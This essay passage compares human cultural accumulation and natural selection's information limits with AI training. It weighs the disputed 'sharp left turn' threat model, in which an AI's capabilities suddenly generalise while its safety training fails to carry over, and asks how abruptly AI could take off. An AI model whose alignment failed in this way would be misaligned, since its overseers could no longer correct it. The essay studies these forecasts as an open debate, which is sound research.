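When p + g is below 1, knowledge still levels off, now at i / (1 − p − g). When p + g is above 1, knowledge grows without limit. If g is 0.05, for example, knowledge levels off at 20i in a group that passes on 90% of it and at 100i in a group that passes on 94%, but it keeps growing in a group that passes on 96%.

In this model, a gradual improvement in copying can take a species across a threshold between stagnation and endless growth. The change may not look dramatic at the time, because at 96% copying accuracy knowledge eventually grows by only 1% per generation and takes about 70 generations, or some 1,700 years, to double. The real process is more complicated, since larger populations contain more inventors and some knowledge is wrong. But the model fits a history in which people with modern brains progressed slowly for a very long time before progress became fast.

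### Animals that learn what they could not invent

Two experiments published in March 2024 are strong evidence that some animals other than humans can learn from others a skill too difficult to invent alone. Until recently, many researchers thought only humans could do this.

In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees in Zambia a machine that dispensed peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in a hole and push the drawer back. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months, although they were motivated enough to break the lid off. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over the following sessions, 14 others learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successful attempts.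 Many never learned it, including one that watched 406 successful attempts.

Bridges and colleagues built a box for bumblebees in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Two colonies tried for 12 days and another for 24, and no bee opened the box. Even the bees trained as demonstrators learned to push the blue tab only after the researchers temporarily put a reward under it. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned both steps from a demonstrator, without ever getting a reward for the first.

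Both experiments show that animals can learn a skill they could not invent themselves. But human researchers invented the solutions and trained the demonstrators, so the experiments do not show that animals can build up such skills on their own. Animal traditions do sometimes improve. When researchers repeatedly replaced one member of a pair of homing pigeons with a newcomer, the pairs found more efficient routes home, although a single pigeon could in principle have found the final route alone.

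Apes' ability to copy others also seems quite limited. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* (2023), researchers tried six ways of showing four chimpanzees how to make and use stone flakes, a skill our ancestors had at least 2.5 million years ago. None learned it, though four animals are too few to support a conclusion about the whole species.

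The difference between human and animal culture therefore looks more like one of degree than it did a few years ago. In the model, p is above zero for many animals, but p + g has exceeded 1 only for humans. The model doesn't explain why our ancestors crossed that threshold. MacLean (2016) distinguishes what cumulative culture did for human thinking from how humans became so cultural in the first place. Culture could account for nearly all our achievements and still have needed a change in the brain to get started. Much of the argument about AI is over what that change was.

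### The dispute over the sharp left turn

The sharp left turn is the hypothesis that an AI's capabilities will abruptly generalise across many domains, as human capabilities are said to have done. The AI safety researcher Soares (2022) introduced it in *A central AI alignment problem* with an argument from evolution. Humans were never selected for skill at rocketry, but selection on the savannah produced brains that could also master physics and chemistry. Humans then built machines that fly much faster and higher, and carry far more cargo, than any other animal can. Soares expects some AI to make a similar leap into fields far from its training, and predicts that its safety training will not carry over.

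Soares expects the leap because an AI can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from very different training tasks, and an AI that learns enough of them becomes competent in almost every domain. The leap does not require an AI to rewrite its own code, since humans surpassed other animals without redesigning their brains.

Soares's examples fit the argument poorly. Human airspeed and altitude rose sharply with balloons and aeroplanes, nearly 300,000 years after our species appeared, and no person can build an aeroplane without the work of earlier generations. This rise is therefore evidence about societies with a long history of invention, not about what happens when one mind becomes a little more general. Soares expected critics to bring up culture but chose not to argue the point.

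*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) attributes the speed of human progress entirely to culture. Most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die. The next generation inherits genes that selection has changed slightly and starts learning again from almost nothing. Culture let humans keep some of what each generation had learned, which Pope thinks was a huge one-time gain.

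The estimate of its size is rough. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 31.5 million seconds × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates

Selection updates the gene pool once per generation. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. This estimate rests on a guess that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection on a whole species. Even if that guess is too generous by a factor of 1,000, culture would still advance about 100 times faster.

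Pope argues that AI training has no similar waste to remove. An AI company that copied evolution would spend nearly all its computing power on millions of small models, delete each one after training and keep only a slightly better recipe for the next batch. Real companies put most of their computing power into one large model and keep the result. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computation in total tuning the recipe for GPT-4 as it did on the final training run.

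Companies do often train a new model from scratch, which sounds like the same mistake. The loss is small, however, because each model uses so much more computation than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, then all the earlier models together used

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

of the computation in the newest. Recovering all of it would add only about 11%. Even if each model uses just three times as much as the last, the gain would be 50%, which is nothing like a factor of 100,000.

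Pope concludes that we can't infer from the human leap how suddenly AI will improve. Pope compares the leap to the record of a car company whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps, from which other manufacturers have little to learn. Pope does think AI could improve very fast for reasons specific to AI, if AIs come to do most AI research or learn to gather useful new data for themselves, but expects a less abrupt change than the one culture caused.

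Critics object to discarding the evidence entirely. If our ancestors had gained their abilities steadily over millions of years, people would reasonably have taken that as a sign that AI will improve steadily too. Since they did not, their history must be some evidence against steady improvement in AI.

This objection is correct, but how much the observation counts for depends on how sure we are of Pope's explanation. Suppose that, if Pope is right, humans were bound to take off suddenly once they had culture, whatever minds are like in general. If Pope is wrong, suppose that a sudden take-off had a 50% chance if minds tend to improve in jumps and a 10% chance if they do not. Someone who is 70% sure of Pope's explanation before considering the human record should then compare

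0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 with 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73

The human record multiplies the odds that minds improve in jumps by only about 1.2. For someone who is 20% sure of Pope's explanation, it multiplies them by about 2.1. These numbers are invented, but they show that Pope is right to discount the evidence heavily only if we know why human progress accelerated.

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Kulveit points out that animals had many ways to pass on what they had gained in life long before humans existed. Parents teach their young or let them imitate, mothers affect their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. Since so many of these channels evolved, Kulveit doubts that a vast benefit from widening them could have gone unused for so long. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, which fire both when the animal does something and when it watches another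 do it. These make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex, and Kulveit sees them as a means of copying large amounts of behaviour.

The 2024 experiments support Kulveit's main factual claim, since chimpanzees and bees do keep some of what others have learned. The argument from mirror neurons is much weaker, because monkeys have them but imitate poorly. Chimpanzees also did very badly on Herrmann's copying task. One reader replied to Kulveit that without language, none of the other channels can carry much general knowledge about the world. This could matter because, in the model, a species can have real culture for millions of years and gain little from it while p + g stays below the threshold of 1.

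Kulveit explains the take-off differently. Ideas that spread from brain to brain can evolve by themselves, with useful or catchy ones spreading further. Once the average idea reached more than one new person before it died out, a second and much faster evolutionary search began, and it found things like fire, language and trade. On this account, the take-off depended on starting this search, and our ancestors may already have had enough capacity to pass ideas on. Kulveit illustrates this with a fantasy world in which anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits gains a magical advantage, but someone with ample memory could still never happen upon the string.

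We cannot tell what caused human culture to begin by looking only at people today. Our ancestors spent some ten thousand generations adapting to culture after it began, so many of our talents for learning may be results of it. Kulveit compares this with chihuahuas, which are more docile than wolves. Nobody would infer from that difference that the first chihuahuas took over from wolves because they had unused docility.

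Another reader of the essay pointed out that people began farming independently in about six parts of the world. Some of those populations had been apart for tens of thousands of years, so a new mutation is an unlikely trigger. Population growth, accumulated knowledge and the warmer climate after the last ice age are more plausible causes. At least one of the great accelerations in human progress therefore needed no change in the brain, which supports Pope's and Kulveit's views over the idea that a newly general mind immediately transforms the world.

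### What selection was looking for

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Christiano (2018) gives a different reason to doubt that AI will repeat the human leap. Skill at science and technology was mostly irrelevant to how many offspring a chimpanzee had, so selection did little to improve it, and simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at both could go unused for millions of years. When circumstances changed and these abilities began to increase reproductive success, they could improve very quickly.

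Passing on knowledge largely benefits the group, while selection acts mostly on individuals. The first speaker also gains nothing without a listener, and a listener risks being deceived.

AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model useful. If a simple change would make their models much better at research, they have a strong incentive to find it early, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. In fitness-landscape terms, the human leap came from a change in what selection rewarded, whereas AI companies have rewarded usefulness all along.

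In a written debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that selecting for usefulness would change the curve of AI progress, but not that it would make the curve smooth (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but much less than 10% of our effect on the world. Natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years. If those few genes were enough to take apes from cracking nuts to nuclear engineering, some small design changes must improve performance in many fields at once. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers may come across such a change too, whatever they are trying to optimise.

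Culture weakens this inference but doesn't refute it. The new genes gave people an ability to learn from each other, and nuclear engineering came hundreds of thousands of years later. But an ability to learn anything from anyone is very general, and evolution seems to have reached it with few genetic changes. Yudkowsky's point therefore still holds for the ability to learn, which a small change in a mind's design can sharply raise. How quickly the mind's achievements then grow depends on how much there is to learn from.

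Christiano's argument also has a gap, because developers can reward usefulness at every step and still miss an important idea for years if they are all looking elsewhere. Faster chips and more data accumulate in the meantime, so the idea has a large effect when someone finds it. One way to locate the disagreement is to ask what would happen if someone bred monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that had made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. If their abilities would improve smoothly, then the human leap was a product of what selection happened to reward. If they would still stagnate and then leap, the difficulty lies in the space of possible minds, and AI developers would face it too. Nobody can run this experiment, but training AI models loosely resembles it.

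### A simple core of intelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2025) argues that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that large language models lack, and he expects developers to miss it. His evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units and seems to run much the same learning method throughout. The instructions for building it fit in our small genome. Humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with no change in the brain's design.

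Byrnes thinks that once somebody discovers this method, going from unimpressive results to superhuman AI will take between zero and 30 person-years of research. Training would need a thousandth of the computation that companies used for language models in 2022. This would be far more abrupt than any gain recorded for language models.

With so much money at stake, it is less likely that the method exists and nobody has found it. Byrnes concedes that when a technology promises huge profits, a breakthrough rarely arrives many years later than it could have, but gives wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. People can evidently overlook a simple idea for a long time, though neither of these had thousands of well-paid researchers looking for it.

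The human cortex is good evidence that a learning method can work with far less data than language models need, but weaker evidence that the method is powerful on its own. People had the same cortex for more than 280,000 years before they began to farm, and there were millions of them. They later invented rockets with the same brain design, but only with the help of culture.

However, this reply also counts against complacency. The first humans had nobody to learn chemistry from, but an AI that learned as efficiently as a child would have access to nearly everything people have written and could skip the long period of accumulating that knowledge. If Byrnes is right that a learning method this efficient is within reach, human culture makes a sudden gain from it more likely.

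### What AI models inherit, and what they could pass on

Language models learn from text that contains the results of thousands of years of discovery, so AI developers have already made most of the gain that our ancestors made when they began to accumulate knowledge through culture. Pope's argument is strong here because there is no second body of human knowledge of the same size for future models to learn from.

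But models do lose information between conversations. Kulveit suggests explaining something new to GPT-4 and then testing it on the explanation in a new conversation. It fails because the first conversation did not change its parameters. Some products now keep notes between conversations, but a few pages of notes can hold much less than a change to the parameters. A popular model has many millions of conversations a day, and most of what it works out in them never reaches its successor. This loss is more like the one Pope describes in animals than Pope allows, although much of the lost material is routine and would have little value.

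If developers closed this gap, models could begin to learn from each other's work. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a reply to both Soares and Pope, Byrnes argues that this kind of progress requires three things: generating and sharing ideas, weeding out the bad ones, and building on the rest in an open-ended way. Byrnes thinks Pope considered only the sharing. Models are excellent at sharing, since a company can copy a file perfectly, but they would accumulate nonsense if they didn't also check what they shared.

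In the earlier model, AI systems can have p very close to 1. Whether their knowledge grows then depends on g, the rate at which they turn what they know into further correct knowledge. If p is 1, even a small positive g produces growth, and a generation of AI systems can last months instead of decades.

The evidence so far is strongest for sharing between models. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, a practice called distillation. This is mostly evidence that developers who are behind can catch up. A model that only imitates another acquires that model's capabilities, as King acquired knowledge from the Yandruwandha, but adds no new ones.

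Models may also find a better medium than human language for sharing knowledge. Kulveit mentions a proposal by the researcher Eric Drexler that AI systems should exchange knowledge in a form closer to their own internal representations. Today a model usually has to write out many examples in words, and the next model has to reconstruct the knowledge from them. A more direct method would be faster and more efficient, though the models would still have to work out which ideas were true.

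Bad ideas are easiest to reject in mathematics. Byrnes describes how AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could improve by playing against itself because the rules always determined who had won. In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean provide a similarly clear result by checking every step of a formal proof. A model can try many proofs and train on the ones that pass, so its successor starts from a higher level. AI models have already solved open problems in mathematics, which is strong evidence that they can add to human knowledge where a computer can check the answer. It is weaker evidence of a new cultural channel, because a single model can solve many separate problems without building on another model's discoveries.

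Most fields have no equivalent of Lean. Byrnes argues that human mathematicians managed without one for centuries because they could judge whether an idea made sense, and that this judgement improved with practice. Current models clearly have some judgement of this kind, since they often notice and correct their own mistakes. It is unclear whether, in a field such as economics or military strategy, their judgement is good enough for one generation of models to train the next without people removing the errors. If it is not, mistakes will accumulate along with discoveries, and models will still need human experts or slow real-world experiments to tell them apart.

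## How fast natural selection gathers information, compared with training by gradient descent

Pope's claim that culture advances far faster than genes depends on a guess about how much one generation of selection achieves. Population geneticists have been trying to calculate this since 1957. For the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, their limits on new genetic information range from a few kilobytes to many megabytes.

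### The cost of replacing a gene

Selection replaces one gene variant with another only if animals without the new variant leave fewer descendants. In a 1957 paper, reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers* (Haldane, 1990), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths this takes.

The simplest case is an organism with one copy of each gene. Let p be the share of the population that has the new variant and q = 1 − p the share that lacks it. For every carrier that survives to breed, only 1 − k non-carriers do. Selection therefore kills a fraction kq of the population in each generation, and if k is small the non-carriers decline at the rate

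dq/dt = −kq(1 − q)

Adding up kq over the whole replacement gives the total number of these selective deaths, D, as a multiple of the population size. If q starts at q₀ and falls to 0, then

D = ∫ kq dt = ∫ dq / (1 − q) = −ln(1 − q₀) = −ln(p₀)

where p₀ is the share that had the new variant at the start. The strength of selection, k, has cancelled out. A smaller advantage causes fewer deaths per generation, but the variant takes proportionately longer to spread, so the total is the same. If one individual in 10,000 has the variant at the start, D is 9.2, and the population has to lose 9.2 times its own number. Offspring that are never born because their parents were less fertile count as deaths too.

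Animals carry two copies of most genes, which raises the cost, because a single copy of the new variant may help only a little. Haldane thought the cost usually lay between 10 and 100, and took 30 as typical. He also thought that selection would rarely account for more than about 10% of a population per generation over long periods. A species can then complete one replacement, or substitution, every

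30 / 0.1 = 300 generations

If Haldane was right, selection could have made about 800 substitutions in the human lineage over six million years, which is 240,000 generations at 25 years each. Roughly half of the 35 million single-letter differences between human and chimpanzee DNA presumably arose in that lineage, so selection would have caused almost none of them. Such mismatches helped to motivate the geneticist Motoo Kimura's neutral theory, which holds that most genetic differences between species spread by chance.

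### Why 800 is probably too few

Haldane expected his conclusions to need "drastic revision". Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, review what later biologists objected to.

Haldane measured the average animal against an ideal one that already had every beneficial variant then spreading. No such animal is likely to exist. If 100 variants are spreading and each has reached half the population, the chance that one individual has them all is about 1 in 10³⁰, even with only one copy of each gene. Warren Ewens replaced the ideal animal with the best one likely to be alive, which in a population of a million is about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. With one substitution every n generations, each giving an advantage s, the variance in reproductive success is about s/n. If the best living animal may be only 10% better than average, then

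4.9 × √(s/n) = 0.1

For s = 1%, n is about 24, so our lineage had time for 10,000 substitutions instead of 800.

Ewens's correction doesn't remove the limit altogether, because a population still has to produce the offspring that selection eliminates. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein based a limit on that supply alone. If each adult produces K offspring that are available for selection to act on, the minimum gap between substitutions is

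n = −ln(p₀) / ln(K)

If p₀ is one in 10,000 and K is 1.1, which corresponds to Haldane's 10%, the gap is 97 generations for organisms with one copy of each gene. Haldane's method gives 92. Changing the 10% affects the result much more than changing the method does. If K is 2, the gap falls to 13 generations.

The 10% figure was a rough estimate based on the little evidence available in the 1950s. Matheson and colleagues checked it against survival data for 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, grown in eight sets of conditions. In all eight, much more than 10% of deaths contributed to adaptation. Plants in an experiment aren't a good model of wild apes, which have few young, but there is no longer much reason to treat 10% as a general cap.

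Haldane also doubted that selecting several genes at once would save time. He was right about bacteria that copy themselves, but sexual reproduction mixes the parents' genes, so one descendant can inherit beneficial variants from different families. *Resampling the pool of genotypic possibilities* describes earlier simulations by the same team in which favoured variants spread through sexual populations at the same speed regardless of how many genes were under selection.

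Variants that sit close together on a chromosome do interfere with each other, because shuffling rarely separates them. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, calculated that this interference keeps the rate below one substitution per centimorgan every 200 generations. A centimorgan is a stretch of chromosome that shuffling splits about 1% of the time, and the human genome is about 3,500 centimorgans long. The cap for our lineage is therefore about 4 million substitutions. This is not an estimate of what happened, since it ignores the shortage of offspring and the supply of useful mutations. But it is 5,000 times Haldane's figure of 800, which makes his figure a weak basis for an argument about AI.

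### From deaths to bits

To compare selection with other ways of searching, we need a common unit, which substitution counts don't provide. Kimura provided one in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined the information in a genome by how unlikely it was to arise by chance. An outcome with probability P carries −log₂(P) bits, so an outcome with a one-in-eight chance carries three bits.

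A variant with no effect on survival takes over a population with probability p₀, its starting share. If selection makes it take over almost for certain, the population has gained −log₂(p₀) bits. Haldane's cost for the same change is −ln(p₀), so

bits gained per unit of cost = 1 / ln 2 ≈ 1.44

Kimura assumed a substitutional load of 0.199, which lets natural selection accumulate about 0.29 bits of genetic information per generation. He estimated that the ancestors of higher animals had accumulated on the order of 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian. At the same rate, our 240,000 generations would have accumulated about 70,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes, for all adaptations, including those of the brain and immune system.

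The neuroscientist Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995, and defends it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, the species gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. With four offspring, two of which survive to replace their parents, the limit is about one bit. Worden concludes that the human brain contains very little new design information compared with what was already in the mammalian brain.

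Yudkowsky brought this limit into discussions of AI in the essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, which states flatly that a mammalian gene pool can acquire at most one bit per generation. An addendum acknowledges that simulations did not match this claim.

The physicist David MacKay had already found a way around this limit in 1999. In his model, each genome is a string of G good or bad bits, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and the less fit half dies. The population gains about one bit per generation without sex and on the order of √G bits with it.

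The square root comes from the spread of a random sum. If each of G bits is good with probability one half, the number of good bits averages G/2 with a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the better half of a bell curve raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. If the survivors reproduced by cloning, their offspring would have a narrower range of genomes until new mutations arose. Sexual reproduction restores most of the range by shuffling the parents' genes, so the next generation can gain about as much again. For a genome of 10⁸ useful bits, √G is 10,000 bits per generation.

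Worden calls the additive assumption absurd. The enzymes in a chain of reactions all have to work, so their contributions multiply, and one that fails completely can make the rest useless. But multiplication alone doesn't restore the one-bit limit. Selection in MacKay's model depends only on which half of the population is fitter, and a genome with more good bits ranks higher whether the benefits add or multiply. The objection is much stronger where a change helps only in combination with others, because shuffling can then break up good combinations as easily as it makes them.

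### A more general limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that does not depend on additive fitness. They imagine running evolution many times from the same start, with and without selection, and measure how much selection changes the spread of outcomes. If selection produces the same letters at n places in the genome in every run, it contributes 2n bits, since DNA has four letters. If it only makes one letter somewhat more common than it would be by chance, it contributes a fraction of a bit.

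The most a population can gain in one generation is

ΔD ≤ kNC

Here N is the population size, and k is 2 if selection affects the choice of both parents and 1 for organisms that clone themselves. C measures how unequally animals can expect to reproduce:

C = Σ x w log₂(w)

where x is the share of the population with a given genome and w is its expected number of offspring relative to the average. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C is 1.

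The early limits were roughly equal to C, so the new one is higher by a factor of about N. How much of that increase selection can achieve depends on how strong it is. Suppose a new variant appears in one individual and only its carriers breed. The variant takes over in a single generation, but selection has determined the parentage of the entire population, so the gain is only one bit per unit of cost. If the variant instead has a tiny advantage, whether it spreads or disappears depends mostly on chance, and selection only shifts the odds slightly. Selection this weak can yield up to N bits per unit of cost.

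Each weakly selected variant holds very little information, but a genome can contain many of them. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 variable places in the genome, where one variant at each place gave a 1% advantage. Selection maintained about 0.088 bits at each place, or 88 bits in total, while individuals hardly varied in reproductive success.

For humans they assumed N = 10,000 and C = 0.03, which permits 600 bits per generation.

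| Limit | Bits per generation | Over 240,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura | 0.29 | 9 kilobytes |
| Worden, with four offspring per pair | 1 | 30 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 18 megabytes |

Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that our ancestors gained information at the full rate, because some selection was strong and wasteful, and changing conditions can reverse earlier gains. The true figure could be anywhere below the limit. Even so, the higher limit weakens Yudkowsky's premise that selection can have made only a few improvements to the brain in a few million years. That premise follows easily from a limit of 30 kilobytes for the whole body, but not from one of 18 megabytes. It may still be true, since most of the DNA differences between humans and chimpanzees probably have no effect.

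### What a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. At two bits each, it could hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. It holds less than that, because less than 15% of it shows detectable signs of selection.

That is far too little for a wiring diagram of the brain. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ connections would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome can only encode rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which, while chance and learning determine the details. These rules could take up little of the genome. If the brain had 3,000 types of neuron, a complete table of which types may connect would take 9 million bits, less than a five-hundredth of the genome's capacity.

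A language model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits, about 21 times the capacity of the human genome. However, the genome's counterpart is the program that sets up and trains the network, and that program is usually tiny by comparison. The model's size therefore doesn't mean that it needs more design than a human.

Byrnes's argument that intelligence has a simple core relies on the genome being small. The genome's size supports the argument up to a point, since the recipe for a human cortex must fit in well under 750 megabytes. But a short recipe can be very hard to find. Kulveit's magic string has only 128 bits, and someone guessing at random would need around 10³⁸ tries to find it.

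### Advantages too small for selection

Chance also restricts which improvements selection can make. In a small population, luck in who survives and breeds can outweigh a slight advantage. Selection therefore has little effect on any single variant whose advantage is much smaller than 1/(2Nₑ), a threshold called the drift barrier. Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have as much influence as in the real one. It is usually much smaller than the actual population, partly because one period of low numbers affects the gene pool for a long time.

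In the standard theory, a new mutation with advantage s is more likely to take over than one with no effect by a factor of

x / (1 − e⁻ˣ), where x = 4Nₑs

At the threshold, x is 2 and the mutation is 2.3 times as likely to spread as a neutral one. With a tenth of that advantage, it is only 1.10 times as likely. An equally harmful mutation is 0.90 times as likely to spread as a neutral one, so its chances are nearly as good as those of the slightly helpful mutation.

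For an effective human population of about 10,000, the threshold is 1 in 20,000, or 0.005%. A mutation that made people slightly better at reasoning, and so gave them one extra surviving child per 200,000, would spread or disappear almost entirely by luck. Selection can still shift a trait a long way by slightly biasing many such variants at once, as the simulation with 1,000 places showed, even when it can't reliably establish any one of them.

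AI developers face a similar problem when they choose between two ways of training a model. If the two resulting models each answer about half of 10,000 test questions correctly, sampling error alone moves each score by about half a percentage point, so developers can easily miss an improvement of a tenth of a point. Unlike a species, they can use a larger test, and quadrupling the number of questions halves the error.

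### A slope for every parameter

Evolution and training differ most in how much information they get from a single trial. An animal's survival or death is one result for its whole genome, and it doesn't show which genes were responsible. Backpropagation calculates a slope for every parameter from a single error. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes about three times as much computation as running the model once. To get the same slopes by changing one parameter at a time and measuring the result, engineers would need 8 billion runs for each training step.

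They could instead change all the parameters at random, see whether the score improves, and repeat. This is a gradient-free search, and it is closer to what evolution does. A random direction in a space with d dimensions is nearly at right angles to the best one. If engineers average n random directions, weighting each by how much it improved the score, the cosine of the angle between the average and the true gradient is roughly

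√(n / (n + d))

A cosine of 1 means that the two directions coincide. With 30 trials and 8 billion parameters, the cosine is about 0.00006. Raising it to 0.7 would take about as many trials as there are parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a more pessimistic theoretical analysis, in which the difficulty of exploring parameters grows as the square of their number.

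On this reasoning, random search should be hopeless for a large model. But Qiu and colleagues tried it, and it worked.

### Thirty noisy copies

They used an evolution strategy, a gradient-free method that dates from the 1970s, to fine-tune language models, which means giving an already trained model further training for a particular task. Each step goes as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a different set of small random numbers to all the parameters of each copy.
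2. Have every copy attempt the task, and score it.
3. Rescale the scores so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
4. Move the original model's parameters by the average of the 30 sets of random numbers, each weighted by its copy's score.

The last step moves the model towards the changes that helped and away from those that hurt. This resembles sexual reproduction more than cloning, because the next model combines changes from all 30 copies instead of inheriting everything from the best one.

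The Countdown task is to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The researchers compared the evolution strategy with reinforcement learning, the usual method, in which a model attempts tasks and gradient descent makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely. The figures are the percentage of correct answers.

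| Model | Before | Best result with reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies of networks with at most a few million parameters. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) says the success with 30 copies broke a long-held assumption that the method needed populations in the thousands.

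Even 30 may be more than necessary. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that fine-tuning has succeeded with a population of one when the score was a smooth measure of prediction error, while work with pass-or-fail scores often needed about 30. They attribute most of the gap to how researchers designed and rescaled the scores. If two copies get the same number of questions right, the comparison gives no direction for the update. If they differ by one question, rescaling turns the scores into +1 and −1, just as if they differed by fifty. Small populations can therefore fail because of the scoring, although Cho and Han don't claim that two copies are always enough.

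So few copies are probably enough because the effective dimension of the problem is far smaller than the number of parameters. The effective dimension is the number of independent directions in which a change makes much difference to the score. Random changes in the other directions do little harm. If only 100 directions mattered, d in the formula would be 100, and 30 trials would give a cosine of about 0.5 among those directions, which is enough for steady progress.

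This explanation fits fine-tuning well. Pre-training by gradient descent has already given the model most of the arithmetic and language that Countdown requires, and the model mainly needs to learn to apply them. The experiment is therefore not evidence that 30 random copies would be enough to train a language model from scratch, when random search probably faces many more important directions.

The number of parameters is a bad measure of how much slower evolution is than gradient descent. Evolution also spent most of its time modifying animals that could already survive and reproduce, and the effective dimension of that search is unknown.

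### One bit per attempt

Backpropagation makes good use of the information in an error, but it can't add any. How much there is depends on the task.

A model learning to predict text has its prediction checked against the actual text at every word. If the model gave the actual next word a probability of one quarter, seeing that word provides −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits, of information. At that rate, a thousand-word article provides about 2,000 bits.

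Reinforcement learning can provide much less. Suppose a model writes a thousand-word solution and a computer marks it only as right or wrong. If the chance of success is p, the average information in the mark is

H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is one half. It falls to 0.08 bits when the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and to 0.01 when it succeeds once in a thousand. Gradient descent still adjusts every parameter, but it has no information about which of the thousand words made the solution right or wrong, so most of the adjustment is noise. Evolution is in a similar position, because it gets only one result from a whole life.

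Like selection, training can stall when every attempt has the same result. GRPO, a common training method, compares attempts at the same problem in groups. If the model succeeds 1% of the time and makes eight attempts per group, all eight fail in 92% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Selection has no effect when all animals have the same expected number of offspring, because C in the formula of Hledík and colleagues is then zero.

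Developers have ways around this that evolution lacks. They can choose problems that the model solves about half the time, or replace the single mark with a more detailed score, such as one with 16 equally likely values, which provides 4 bits. They can also run many attempts at once. In principle, 70,000 pass-or-fail attempts at even odds provide as many bits as Kimura's limit allows for all of human evolution since the split from chimpanzees. This compares only the number of bits, and a bit about an arithmetic puzzle may be much less useful than a bit about how to build a brain.

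### Which limits apply to AI

The numerical speed limits on selection don't apply to gradient descent, because they depend on birth rates, population sizes and generation length, which have no equivalent in a network that learns from text. So the slow evolution of the human brain is not evidence that AI will improve slowly. Pope's contrast between brains and genes still holds, though less strongly, since selection may gain hundreds of bits per generation instead of one, and what an animal learns is still lost when it dies.

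How much faster gradient descent is than evolution depends on the task. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters at once, which makes it roughly billions of times faster when every parameter matters and each example is rich in information, as in the early training of a language model. It has no such advantage in fine-tuning on a simple task, where 30 random trials per step can beat reinforcement learning.

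Neither natural selection nor gradient descent can gain more information from a test than the result contains. This limit will matter more as developers train AI systems on longer tasks. A system that works on a piece of software for a day and then receives only a pass or fail gains at most one bit of information from that day's computation. Developers who want faster progress on such tasks will have to run many copies, find ways to judge unfinished work, or rely on what the model has already learned from text.

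## Evolvability: when selection can and cannot reach a better design

The speed limits on selection concern how fast a population can gain information when useful variants are available, not whether such variants will appear. A population can have plenty of time and offspring and still stop improving because every small change to its design makes it worse. Evolvability is the capacity of a population or design to produce heritable variation that selection can use. An unstated premise of the ceiling argument is that brains are highly evolvable. If selection on brains often got stuck, human minds could be well short of the best that evolution could have produced, let alone the best that engineers could build.

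### Peaks and valleys

On a fitness landscape, two genomes are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other. A local peak is a genome that is fitter than all its neighbours, although a fitter genome may exist further away. The less fit genomes between the two form a valley.

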